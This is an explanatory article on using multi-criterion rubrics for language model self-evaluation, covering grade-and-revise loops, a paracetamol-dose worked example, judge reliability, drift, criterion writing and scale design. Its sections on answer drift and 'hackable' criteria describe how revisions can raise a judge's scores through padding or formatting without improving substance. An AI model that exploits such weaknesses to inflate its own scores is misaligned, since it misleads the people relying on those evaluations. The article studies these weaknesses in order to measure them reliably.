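# Multi-criterion rubrics for language model self-evaluation: reliability and drift

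## How a model grades and revises its own work with a rubric

A rubric is a written set of criteria for scoring a piece of work. Developers use rubrics to make a language model grade its own answers. The model writes an answer and scores it on each criterion, such as correctness, completeness, safety and style. It then revises the answer based on the scores and scores the new version. This cycle is called a self-evaluation loop, and a language model that does the scoring is called a judge. Rising scores may mean that the answers have improved, or that the model has found wording that the judge happens to score highly. The main difficulty of the method is telling these two cases apart.

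Developers use models as judges because most chatbot requests have no single correct answer that a short program could check. Thousands of different explanations of a tenancy agreement would be acceptable, for example. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made this case in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, adding that human raters are slow and expensive. Their best judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, agreed with human voters on which of two answers was better more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. It did much worse on mathematics. In 20 trials on ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times, including at least once on an elementary problem that it solved correctly when asked separately. The answer it was grading had misled it. Including a reference solution in the prompt cut the failures to 3. GPT-4 is now an old model, but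 any model that grades its own work might be misled by its draft in the same way.

Scoring each quality separately comes from education, where teachers call it analytic scoring. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) described the loop in its modern form, with one model writing, criticising and rewriting. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 score news summaries on one criterion at a time, from a written definition and usually on a scale of 1 to 5. Its scores were closer to human ratings than those of the earlier automatic metrics it was compared with. Later benchmarks were built from checks, which are criteria written as single yes-or-no questions. TICK appeared in 2024 and HealthBench, which covers medical answers, in 2025. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces this line up to rubric rewards, where developers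 train a model on its rubric scores.

### A rubric for a question about paracetamol

Suppose an adult with a cold asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to take for a headache. *Paracetamol for adults*, published by Britain's National Health Service (NHS), gives the dose as one or two 500 mg tablets, with at least four hours between doses and no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. People who weigh less than 50 kg may need a lower dose. The guidance also warns against taking paracetamol with other medicines that contain it, such as cold and flu remedies, and says that anyone who has taken more than the packet allows should contact NHS 111, an advice line. The FDA's *Don't Overuse Acetaminophen* (acetaminophen is the American name for paracetamol) gives the same adult maximum, 4,000 mg a day across all medicines, because an overdose can cause severe liver damage.

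The model drafts this reply: "Take one or two 500 mg tablets, and leave at least four hours between doses. You can take them with or without food."

Nothing in it is false. But someone who takes two tablets every four hours, day and night, will get through twelve in 24 hours. That is 6,000 mg, half as much again as the limit, and the cold remedy on the bedside table may add more. A short rubric, with 0 to 2 points per criterion, could bring this out:

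| Criterion | What earns 2 points | Draft | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Every dose, gap and limit in the answer agrees with NHS guidance | 2 | 2 |
| Completeness | The answer gives the single dose, the gap and the 24-hour maximum | 1 | 2 |
| Safety | The answer warns about other products with paracetamol and names a place to get help after taking too much | 0 | 2 |
| Style | Plain words, dose first, five sentences at most | 2 | 2 |
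| Total | | 5 | 8 |

### One turn of the loop

Madaan and colleagues wrote the loop down as three calls to the same model M, each with its own prompt p. For a question x:

- Draft: y₀ = M(p_gen, x)
- Feedback: fbₜ = M(p_fb, x, yₜ)
- Revision: yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine, x, y₀, fb₀, …, yₜ, fbₜ)

Here yₜ is the answer after t revisions and fbₜ is the feedback on it. The revision prompt includes all earlier answers and feedback so that the model does not repeat mistakes already identified in the feedback.

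The judge first gives the paracetamol draft the scores in the third column, 2, 1, 0 and 2. It then writes feedback on whatever fell short: add the maximum of eight tablets in 24 hours, warn about cold remedies, and say where to get help. When Madaan and colleagues tested feedback this specific, it improved the results, but by how much depended on the task. In sentiment reversal, where the model rewrites a review to express the opposite opinion, the loop scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. The gap was small when the task was to make code run faster (27.5, 26.0 and 24.8).

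The model now revises its answer: "Take one or two 500 mg tablets, leave at least four hours between doses, and take no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. Some cold and flu remedies also contain paracetamol, so don't combine them. If you have taken more than the packet says, contact NHS 111." The judge gives the new version 8 out of 8.

The last step is to decide when to stop, and a simple rule is to stop when every criterion has full marks or after three revisions, whichever comes first. The cap matters because some loops never converge and later revisions tend to improve the output less. When Madaan and colleagues asked models to write a sentence using up to 30 given concepts, the score rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after the first revision, to 46.7 after the second, and to 49.7 after the third.

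Commercial tools now run loops of this kind. *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a vendor's tutorial for the AI company Anthropic's agent platform, logs a single run in which a Claude model wrote a brief on the economics of fast chargers for electric cars. After each draft, the platform gave the rubric and the brief, without the writer's reasoning, to a fresh copy of the same model. This copy was a blind judge, one that sees a single answer without earlier drafts or feedback, and it could open the web pages that the brief cited. The first draft met five of seven coverage criteria. One of the two failures was a charging company's net loss, which the writer had taken from a news article although the rubric required an official annual or quarterly report. The writer then found a document on the US securities regulator's website, but the judge rejected it because it was a press release that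 the company had filed there. The next revision cited the report data and passed, about 13 minutes after the start. This changed the substance of the brief, and the judge required it only because Nowicki and Bhat had written the distinction between these sources into the rubric.

Anthropic's *Define outcomes* limits revision to three iterations by default and 20 at most. LangChain's *Grading rubrics*, the manual for a rival tool, has the same default. Both tools require every criterion to pass, but LangChain's judge is often a smaller and cheaper model than the writer. An OpenAI prompting guide for GPT-5 advised users to have the model write its own rubric of five to seven categories, keep it hidden, and start again until the answer does well on all of them. This method has no separate judge, so the reasoning that produced the draft can influence the scoring.

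Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that grade-and-revise loops raised task success by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop. The announcement doesn't explain how Anthropic measured success, which matters because scores in these loops can rise without the work improving. Madaan and colleagues found large gains on most of their seven tasks but almost none on mathematics, where the model judged its answers poorly and ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The gain on mathematics grew to more than 5% when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong.

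### One score or several, one rubric or many

A judge can also give a single overall score, which Chen and colleagues call holistic. This takes less computation but hides which criteria an answer fails. For example, a second reply to the paracetamol question might include all the warnings but give the daily maximum as twelve tablets. It might score 0 for correctness, 2 for completeness, 2 for safety and 1 for style. The total is 5 points, the same as the first draft, although the fault is different and more dangerous. Separate scores show the writer what to repair. They also let a developer find out which criteria a judge scores consistently, an advantage that Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) emphasize in *Autorubric*, a software framework for rubric scoring. Separate scores can also show when a revision improves an answer in one respect and harms it in another. Madaan and colleagues saw such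 revisions and had the model score each aspect so that they could pick the best version overall, which was not always the latest.

The other choice is whether to use one rubric for every task or write a new one for each. Rao and Callison-Burch worked with both kinds. Their test set, CHARM-100, applies the same six criteria, such as factual accuracy and helpfulness, to 100 chatbot conversations. ResearcherBench, a benchmark for AI research assistants, has a separate expert-written rubric for each of its 65 questions, with 931 criteria in all. A general rubric takes little work and makes scores comparable across tasks, but its criteria are broad, such as "completeness", so the judge has to know what a complete answer contains. A rubric for one task can list specifics, such as the eight tablets in the paracetamol example. HealthBench combines the two approaches. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench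 in Action* (2025), each criterion is tagged with one of five general qualities (accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality, instruction following), so developers can add up results by quality across very different questions. The paracetamol rubric does something similar on a small scale, with general names in the first column and specific requirements in the second.

### Reliability and validity

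A judge's reliability is how far its scores stay the same when someone repeats the judging or replaces the judge. Validity is how far the scores reflect the quality they are meant to measure. A bathroom scale that reads 68, 73 and 70 kg for the same person within a minute is unreliable. If it reads 75 kg every time for someone who weighs 70 kg, it is reliable, but its readings are not valid. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, take this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences, where random errors reduce reliability and systematic errors reduce validity. They criticize research on model judges, with some justification, for mostly studying reliability.

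Averaging repeated scores reduces random error but not systematic error. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that grade essays, found that repeated calls made a judge's score more stable but no more accurate. Two of the models tracked human scores equally well but differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays, like two scales with different zero points. The revised paracetamol answer shows another kind of systematic error. It omits that people under 50 kg may need less, but the rubric has no criterion for this, so any careful judge will give it 8 out of 8 every time.

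To measure agreement, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Take the check "Does the answer give the 24-hour maximum?" and suppose that a human and a judge each apply it to 100 answers:

| | Human: pass | Human: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Judge: fail | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 85 answers, which sounds good. But the judge passes 90% of answers and the human 85%, so if both handed out their verdicts at random in those proportions, they would both pass 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the answers and both fail 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%. Chance alone gives 78% agreement. Kappa is the share of the remaining room that the two actually fill:

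κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The low value is consistent with the table, where the judge caught 5 of the 15 answers that the human failed. Kappa is also lower than raw agreement in real evaluations. On ResearcherBench, Rao and Callison-Burch found that two model judges gave the same verdict on 78.5% of criterion decisions, for a kappa of 0.53.

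Kappa between two judges is evidence of reliability, while kappa between a judge and a human is also evidence of validity, provided the human labels are right. Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that human labels are often right, pointing to ratings collected with vague instructions and undefined criteria.

### Answers, rubrics and judges can all drift

When a model repeatedly grades and revises its own work, its scores can rise because of better answers or because of drift, and the repair depends on what has drifted.

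Answer drift occurs when successive answers score higher without improving in the quality the rubric was meant to measure. Superficial changes, which alter wording, length or format but not substance, can be enough to raise a score. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded list before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each chose the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. The experiment did not involve a loop, but one with Claude-v1 or GPT-3.5 as the judge would reward padding at every revision. Researchers have since looked for this effect by having models revise essays against a fixed rubric.

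Rubric drift occurs when somebody changes the standard by revising the rubric's text. Suppose a developer finds the safety scores discouraging and shortens that criterion to "mentions safe use". The first paracetamol draft, with its four-hour gap, could now earn 2 points for safety instead of 0, even though neither the answer nor the judge has changed. Revisions can also tighten the standard. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) switched a judge to a stricter scoring prompt, and the change in scores could look like a decline in the product under evaluation. Li counts this as a change in the judge. For a loop, it is more useful to distinguish changes to the rubric from changes to the model, since anyone can restore an old rubric, while an old model may no longer be available.

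Judge drift is a change in the score of the same answer under the same rubric, caused by a change in the judge model. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had two successive versions of Mistral-Small score the same 300 research proposals. The newer version gave 93% of them a single score, and 59% of the top-ranked group changed. It still wrote a different, fitting rationale for each proposal, so a developer who read only the explanations would not have noticed the change. In self-evaluation, the same model writes and judges the answer, so an update changes both the writer and the judge, and a later jump in scores could come from either.

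### The hope behind separate criteria

People use rubrics despite the extra work because they hope separate criteria will stop a judge from mistaking polish for substance. A judge that gives one overall grade can let fluent prose and tidy headings make up for a missing fact. If correctness and safety have their own scores, good prose should raise only the style score, and a model should be able to raise a zero for safety only by making the answer safer.

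The rejected press release in Nowicki and Bhat's run is consistent with this hope, but other evidence counts against it. Chehbouni and colleagues cite experiments in which judges confused fluency with relevance and used their own reading of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave summaries by GPT-3.5 higher scores than summaries by human writers, even where human raters preferred the human ones. One explanation they offer is that a model may apply the same idea of quality when it writes and when it scores. In a self-evaluation loop, the same model normally does both. A model that overlooked cold remedies while drafting may well overlook them again if the rubric only requires the answer to be safe. It is much more likely to notice the omission if the rubric mentions other products that contain paracetamol.

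## Writing the criteria

"Correct, complete, safe and well written" describes a good answer, but a judge can't apply it as it stands. Two careful people could read the first paracetamol draft and disagree about whether it is safe. A usable criterion specifies in advance what counts as meeting it.

*Rubricon*, a system for generating rubrics, comes with a short guide to writing a single criterion. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) ask for an explicit pass condition and only one requirement per criterion. A judge should also be able to apply the criterion without looking anything up or reading the other criteria. These last two rules suit their own judge, which receives the answer and one criterion but not the original question. Other judges also receive a source document. In either case, the judge must decide from the material it is given, so any fact that a criterion depends on must appear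 in the criterion or in the source document, if there is one.

### Rewriting "the answer is safe"

The safety criterion for the dose question can be rewritten in five steps:

| Step | Wording | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the answer safe? | The judge has to decide what "safe" means |
| 2 | Does the answer warn about the dangers of paracetamol? | It names no danger, so "use with care" might pass |
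| 3 | Does the answer warn about other products with paracetamol and name a place to get help after taking too much? | It covers two matters, and an answer may deal with only one |
| 4 | Does the answer warn about other products with paracetamol? | "Ask a pharmacist about other medicines" might or might not count |
| 5 | Does the answer tell the reader not to combine paracetamol with other products that contain it, such as cold and flu remedies? A general warning about other medicines does not count. Source: NHS, *Paracetamol for adults* | |

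The second half of step 3 becomes a separate check: "Does the answer name a service to contact after taking more than the packet allows? NHS 111, a poison centre and an emergency department all count." The check lists alternatives because accepting only NHS 111 would fail a good answer to someone in Ohio.

The first paracetamol draft fails both checks and the revision passes both. Adding "Does the answer explain how an overdose damages the liver?" as a third check would make good short answers fail. The explanation would be true and relevant, but a person with a headache doesn't need it.

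The criterion "well written" can become "Does the dose come in the first sentence?" and "Is the answer five sentences or shorter?" Correctness and completeness take more work, because an answer can be wrong or incomplete in many ways. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) describes DeCE, a method that scores the two separately. It starts from an expert's answer to a legal question, in which lawyers have marked what a reply must contain and what is only helpful. To test correctness, a judge breaks the reply into claims and calculates the share that the expert's answer supports, called precision. To test completeness, a model turns the required part of the expert's answer into checks, and the judge calculates the share that the reply meets, called recall.

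The NHS guidance can serve as the expert's answer to the dose question. It contains six required items: the single dose, the gap between doses, the 24-hour maximum, the lower dose for people under 50 kg, the warning about other products, and where to get help. All three claims in the first draft are correct, so its precision is 3/3, but it covers only two of the six items, so its recall is 0.33. The revision covers five, which raises recall to 0.83. It omits the lower dose for people under 50 kg, as did the original rubric. Going through the source item by item reveals such gaps.

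### How the content of a rubric sets its strictness

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, compared how much the choice of criteria and the choice of judge matter. They invented 12 cloud computing systems, each with an inventory of its settings, two planted security problems, and several minor points that a report could mention or leave out. Each system had two correct security reports and four with a single flaw, for a total of 24 correct reports and 48 flawed ones. The flaws were a missed problem, an invented problem, a problem placed on the wrong resource, or an exaggerated consequence. A judge read the inventory, the report and a rubric, and a report passed only if the judge answered yes to every check.

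Each rubric was described by two rates. "Correct passed" is the share of good answers the rubric passes, and "flawed caught" is the share of bad answers it fails.

One rubric had six hand-written checks per system. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the other from the inventories, with twelve checks per system. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then judged the reports with each rubric in three layouts:

| Layout of the checks | Correct passed, hand-written | Correct passed, model-written |
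|---|---|---|
| List of yes-no questions | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| One paragraph | 97.9% | 4.2% |
| Each check scored 1 to 5, with 4 needed to pass | 95.8% | 8.3% |

All six combinations of judge and list caught every flawed report. Changing the judge made little difference to how many correct reports passed. Across Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the hand-written list passed 95.8 to 100% of correct reports and the model-written list passed 0 to 4.2%. One report out of 24 is about four percentage points, so the differences between judges using the same list could easily be noise, but the difference between the two lists is too large to be.

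In the storage system, for example, payroll files were open to anyone on the internet, and the logging that would have recorded who read them was off. A correct report named both problems. The model-written checks also tested whether the report recommended closing off the files, whether it mentioned missing resource locks or gaps in the recovery of deleted files, and whether each finding came with a remedy. But the task was to report problems, and the correct reports proposed no remedies. Each check looks sensible by itself, so this fault is hard to spot by reading the rubric. In a self-evaluation loop, the judge would repeatedly send back a correct report, and the writer would pad it with unrequested advice.

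The number of checks does not explain why the model-written rubric rejected so many correct reports. When Asgari and colleagues extended the hand-written rubric from two checks to four and then six, the share of flawed reports it caught rose from 52.1% to 74.0% and then 100%, while the share of correct reports it passed stayed at 95.8%. The first four model-written checks alone passed only 20.8% of correct reports.

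Without a rubric, the judges made the opposite error. When asked only whether each report was correct, all three passed every correct report, but they also passed most of the reports that left out a planted problem. Sonnet passed all of these, Haiku 83.3% and Opus 75.0%. The prompt did not mention completeness, and a report that omits a finding contains no false statement. The first paracetamol draft has the same kind of fault.

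Even the hand-written rubric had a gap of this sort. In a larger set of 108 reports, Asgari and colleagues added one more real weakness to each inventory, which the rubric's author had not planned for. The hand-written checks caught none of the 12 reports that left it out. Another rubric caught all 12 because it included an open check on whether the report mentioned every other weakness in the inventory. Opus had revised that rubric after seeing reports with correct labels, so this result may not apply to revision without labels. For the dose question, an open check might read: "Does the answer include every limit in the NHS guidance that applies to an adult taking paracetamol for a headache?" Without the words after "guidance", an answer would have to include every limit on the page to pass.

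When the criteria were very general, the result did depend on the judge, because some models gave top marks more readily than others. Asgari and colleagues had each model rate reports from 1 to 5 for groundedness, completeness and actionability, and a report passed only if it scored 5 on all three. Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%.

All of these judges were Claude models, so the experiment can't show that judges from different companies would agree. There is some evidence that they do. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) compared five judges, including models from OpenAI and Google, on medical rubrics written by physicians. The judges agreed closely on whether an answer met a given criterion, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.88.

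### The same effect with human labels

The security reports were synthetic, so Asgari and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on two datasets with human labels. From SummEdits they took 146 summaries of conversations, half of them consistent with the conversation. From RAGTruth they took 160 answers and news summaries based on supplied texts, half of them faithful to the text. Opus wrote ten general checks for each dataset, in order of importance, and Sonnet judged with the first three, the first six or all ten. Each cell gives correct passed, then flawed caught:

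| Rubric | SummEdits | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| None, overall verdict only | 91.1% / 76.0% | 80.6% / 88.1% |
| 3 checks | 86.3% / 77.4% | 77.5% / 92.5% |
| 6 checks | 79.5% / 80.8% | 55.6% / 96.2% |
| 10 checks | 76.7% / 83.6% | 41.2% / 95.0% |

On SummEdits, the extra checks caught some additional errors but moderately reduced the share of correct summaries that passed. On RAGTruth, going from three checks to ten lowered the share of faithful responses that passed by 36 points and caught almost no additional errors. One check, which prohibited conclusions beyond what the source directly supports, failed 21 or 22 of the 40 faithful answers to questions. Answering a question from several passages usually requires drawing a small conclusion from them, which the human annotators had accepted. Layout also mattered on RAGTruth, unlike in the security task. When the judge read the same ten checks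 as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, 75.0% of faithful responses passed, because one borderline "no" no longer decided the result.

### Why accuracy can hide an over-strict rubric

A developer who tested the model-written security rubric might never have noticed the problem. People often test judges by planting errors in good answers, which produces a test set made up mostly of bad ones. If f is the flawed share of the set, then

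accuracy = f × flawed caught + (1 − f) × correct passed

Another rubric that Opus wrote for the security task, with 4 to 10 checks per system, passed 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones. On a set that is 90% flawed, its accuracy is 0.9 × 98.6 + 0.1 × 5.6 ≈ 89%. The table applies the formula to this rubric, to the hand-written one (both as measured on the 108 reports), and to a judge that fails everything without reading it:

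| | Correct passed | Flawed caught | Accuracy, 90% flawed | Accuracy, 50% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rubric | 97.2% | 83.3% | 84.7% | 90.3% |
| Model-written rubric | 5.6% | 98.6% | 89.3% | 52.1% |
| Fail everything | 0% | 100% | 90.0% | 50.0% |

On the lopsided set, the ranking is reversed, and the judge that reads nothing comes first. Reporting both rates avoids this, as does reporting their average, balanced accuracy, which is in the last column of the table.

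### General and task-specific criteria

Both the first paracetamol draft and the revision would meet a general criterion such as "Is the information accurate?" Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, tested how often this happens. Each question came from HealthBench and had a good answer, written by a physician, and a bad one. Qwen models scored both answers in four ways: with no rubric, with HealthBench's five general qualities, with 37 criteria shared across many questions, and with the physicians' criteria for that question. The models picked out the good answer most often when they used the question-specific criteria. The coarser criteria produced many ties because the models marked both answers as meeting them.

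The test probably makes specific criteria look somewhat better than they are. Dhole made the bad answers by instructing a model to satisfy rubrics for other, randomly chosen questions, so the answers were likely to miss what the original question needed. In practice, a bad answer is often on topic but wrong in one detail.

Experts scored 100 replies to legal questions, and DeCE's combined score correlated with theirs at 0.78. A judge that gave one overall score reached 0.35. Two methods that rated precision and recall without question-specific criteria reached 0.42 and 0.48, although they also had the expert's answer to compare with. Only one expert scored each reply. The experts also judged precision and recall against question-specific criteria, which may have brought their scores closer to DeCE's than a lawyer's unguided opinion would have been.

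Specific criteria therefore seem better at distinguishing between answers, but a specific criterion can still be inappropriate. The checks that failed nearly every correct security report were highly specific, naming accounts, settings and remedies.

### Rubrics written by people and by models

Writing a rubric for every question is slow, so developers would like models to do it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested how well this works by keeping the judge the same and changing only the author of the rubric. Their test set has 1,147 pairs of answers, chosen to be difficult. In many of them the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. Human annotators wrote two to ten yes-no checks for each instruction without seeing the answers. The table shows how often four of the judges chose the answer that people preferred:

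| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Writing more rubrics didn't help GPT-4o-mini, which scored 48.0% with four rubrics of its own and 46.8% with 32, when guessing would give 50%. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with just two human checks per question. The gap between model-written and human rubrics was widest on safety, where model-written rubrics led to the right choice in only 25 to 39% of pairs and human ones in about 89 to 95%.

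One instruction was to write Java code that translates SQL queries to MongoDB, covering "all the cases". That isn't feasible, and the human rubric required the answer to acknowledge this. The model's rubric required a particular library and design pattern. Using that rubric, the judge accepted an answer that claimed to handle every case and rejected one that stated its limits.

Chen and colleagues draw on this research to conclude that model-written rubrics favor format and length and neglect feasibility and safety. The evidence that they favor format is mostly individual cases like this one. The security rubric fits the pattern, though, since its twelfth check required clearly organized findings, each with a severity and a remedy. Zhang and colleagues also found that 13.7% of model-written criteria were strict but barely necessary, compared with 8.4% of human-written ones. In a loop, a rubric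 with this bias would reward superficial changes even if the judge applied it perfectly.

Models can also give a criterion the wrong sign. Dhole shows a rubric that the small model Qwen3-14B wrote for the case of a woman in labour at a rural health post. Five of its ten criteria describe good behaviour, such as not playing down the urgency, but carry negative points. The judge adds up the points for every criterion an answer meets, so a perfect answer would gain 17 points, lose 17 and score zero. Over 300 questions, physicians' answers scored an average of −0.035 under the model's rubrics and 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics, and reversed signs may be part of the reason. The remedy is to word every criterion so that meeting it is good.

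Opus 5.5, which is newer than the models in these two studies, made the same kind of mistake as the author of the SQL rubric. Models do much better when an expert has already decided what an answer needs. In the DeCE project, lawyers reviewed all 979 criteria that a model had extracted from experts' answers. They changed 11.95% of them, discarded 0.7% and added 2.0%. That model had the required points marked for it, whereas Opus had to guess which facts in its inventory belonged in a report. Examples also help, though less. When Dhole showed Qwen3-14B the physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions, it missed 41% of the physicians' criteria instead of 56%, but it repeated itself more. It makes sense for a person to decide what the answer must contain and for a model to draft the checks.

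### Nine ways for a rubric to fail

Human rubrics have faults of their own. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, present a list of nine, called RIFT, which grew out of experts' criticisms of 85 rubrics. The examples below apply it to the dose question:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Is the advice responsible?" |
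| Ungrounded verification: no facts to check against | "Is the dose right?", with no dose supplied |
| Non-atomic: several requirements in one | "Does it give the maximum and warn about cold remedies?" |
| Missing criteria | Nothing about the 24-hour maximum |
| Rigid: stricter than the task | The maximum must be in milligrams, so "eight tablets" fails |
| Redundant criteria | Two checks for the same warning |
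| Hackability: easy to satisfy without a good answer | "Does it contain at least five warnings?" |
| Misaligned: grades something else | "Does it explain what causes colds?" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Style is worth more points than safety |

In these terms, the model-written security checks were misaligned or rigid.

Dixit and Hosseini used an earlier version of the list, with eight failures, to examine physicians' rubrics. Five models, by majority vote, judged 55.9% of the criteria in HealthBench Professional, a benchmark built on clinicians' conversations, to be misaligned or rigid, and 11.3% to be non-atomic. These figures deserve caution because the models often disagreed about which criteria were at fault (kappas of 0.08 to 0.30). When Aich and colleagues planted known faults in expert-written rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name them, it was right 56.7% of the time. It recognized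 an undamaged rubric as sound in only 18% of cases and answered "misaligned" far too often, so the 55.9% may well be inflated.

The effect of non-atomic criteria is better established, because Dixit and Hosseini measured it. They split each bundled criterion into parts, shared its points equally among them, and had the same judge grade the same answers again. Splitting "at least one of the following" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points in the affected conversations, because an answer that met one item no longer got full credit. Splitting "all of the following" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points in the one comparison reported, because partial answers now earned some credit. The ranking of the six models they compared did not change. Bundling can do more harm in a loop, which compares successive versions of one answer, because a revision that adds the second of three required warnings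 scores no better than the draft. Some criteria should still be bundled, such as the check about where to get help. It accepts any one of three services, and splitting it would penalize an answer for naming only the one the reader needs.

Reading a rubric against this list will not find every fault, so it helps to try the checks on real answers before the loop starts. Tkachenko and colleagues collect answers from a stronger and a weaker model and remove any criterion that the weaker model's answers pass clearly more often. They also remove criteria that an evasive answer could satisfy. Asgari and colleagues recommend looking for checks that fail nearly every answer, good or bad, since these almost always demand something outside the task. This needs no labels, but somebody has to look at each such check before deleting it. If every draft of the paracetamol answer leaves out the lower dose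 for people under 50 kg, a check for that dose will correctly fail them all.

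## Choosing scales, weights and pass rules

After writing the criteria, a developer has to decide which answers the judge may give for each one and how to combine them into a single result. Either decision can change which drafts pass, even with the same criteria and judge.

### Yes-or-no checks and graded scales

A check allows two answers. A graded scale allows several, and each level needs a written definition, called an anchor. Without anchors, one judge's 3 may be another judge's 4. Here is an anchored scale for correctness in the dose question:

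| Score | Correctness |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every dose, gap and limit agrees with NHS guidance |
| 4 | All agree, but one is loosely worded ("about four hours") |
| 3 | None is wrong, but one is too vague to follow ("a few hours") |
| 2 | One figure is wrong |
| 1 | Two or more figures are wrong |

The scale records progress that a yes/no check would miss. If a revision replaces a wrong gap between doses with a vague one, the score rises from 2 to 3, but the answer to "Does every dose, gap and limit agree with NHS guidance?" is "no" both times.

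More levels also give the judge more ways to be wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Gemini-3-Flash's scores on CHARM-100 with reference labels. The model matched the label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the only yes-or-no criterion. On the four graded criteria, it picked the exact level only 38 to 58% of the time but came within one level 85 to 93% of the time. Factual accuracy may be easier to judge than naturalness or helpfulness, so this doesn't prove that two levels are better than five. But because the judge is often off by one level, a one-point rise on a graded criterion is weak evidence that a revision improved anything.

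There is no clear best number of levels. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two raters give identical scores and falls if one rater is consistently higher. Overall, models and humans agreed best on the 0-to-5 scale (0.853), followed by 0 to 100 (0.840) and 0 to 10 (0.805), but for open-ended chatbot answers they agreed best on the 0-to-10 scale. Changing the scale also affected how a model rated the same text. After conversion to a common range, a model's scores on the three scales agreed closely for toxicity (0.949 on average) but less closely for chatbot answers (0.740).

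Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, varied the scale, the detail of the prompt and the model. Ten models rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and another 500 for toxicity. After conversion to a 1-to-7 scale, the average judge was 0.11 points away from the human ratings. The largest shifts came from a scale of −3 to 3, on which judges overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, probably because they treated zero as "neutral" when it was only the midpoint. Changing the scale alone moved one toxicity judge by 0.93 points. Without the −3 to 3 scale, toxicity judges differed by 0.07 points on average. Finer scales did slightly better than coarse ones, whereas Li and colleagues' result might suggest the opposite, but the coarse group included the −3 to 3 scale. A short scale has the practical advantage that someone can write an anchor for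 every level.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the models mark 600 answers to very hard exam questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answer supplied. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and barely changed with the design. But leniency, which they define as the share of a judge's errors that are wrong answers accepted, fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. At 96.5% accuracy, a judge makes 21 errors in 600, so about 17 of them would be wrong answers accepted under the shortest prompt and about 11 under the longest.

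The choice of judge model mattered even more. On 124 answers where nearly all the judges agreed, GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting correct answers, and Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong ones. Another Gemini model had written the answers, which may partly explain the difference. In a self-evaluation loop, a judge that errs like GPT-5.5 sends good answers back for needless revision, while one that errs like Gemini 3.7 Flash stops the loop too early. The reference labels came largely from the judges' own consensus, so the accuracy figure is probably too high, but this affects the contrast between the two models less.

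### Renumbering the same levels

Suppose a developer reverses the correctness scale, so that 1 is the best score and 5 the worst, but keeps the wording of each definition. A judge that follows the definitions will now give a 1 where it used to give a 5. Subtracting the new score from 6 should recover the old one.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tried this with seven judges on five benchmarks. Judges don't repeat themselves perfectly even when nothing changes, so the researchers also ran the normal scale twice and used the agreement between those runs as a baseline. Two judges show why the baseline is necessary:

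| Scoring summaries from 1 to 5 | Same score when repeated | Same score when reversed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 points |

Agreement fell below the baseline in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and by more than two points in 30. The judges look equally robust when only the reversal column is considered.

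Few developers would number a scale backwards on purpose, although some familiar scales, such as German school grades, do run that way. The effect of reversed numbering matters more generally because it means that a judge's score depends partly on the number itself, even when the anchors are carefully written. For most judges, the effect was smallest when they checked a summary for consistency with its source, and largest when they rated coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that scores change less when the judge can compare the answer with something outside it. Safety doesn't fit this explanation well, since it was among the most affected qualities on another benchmark even though its criteria were fairly explicit.

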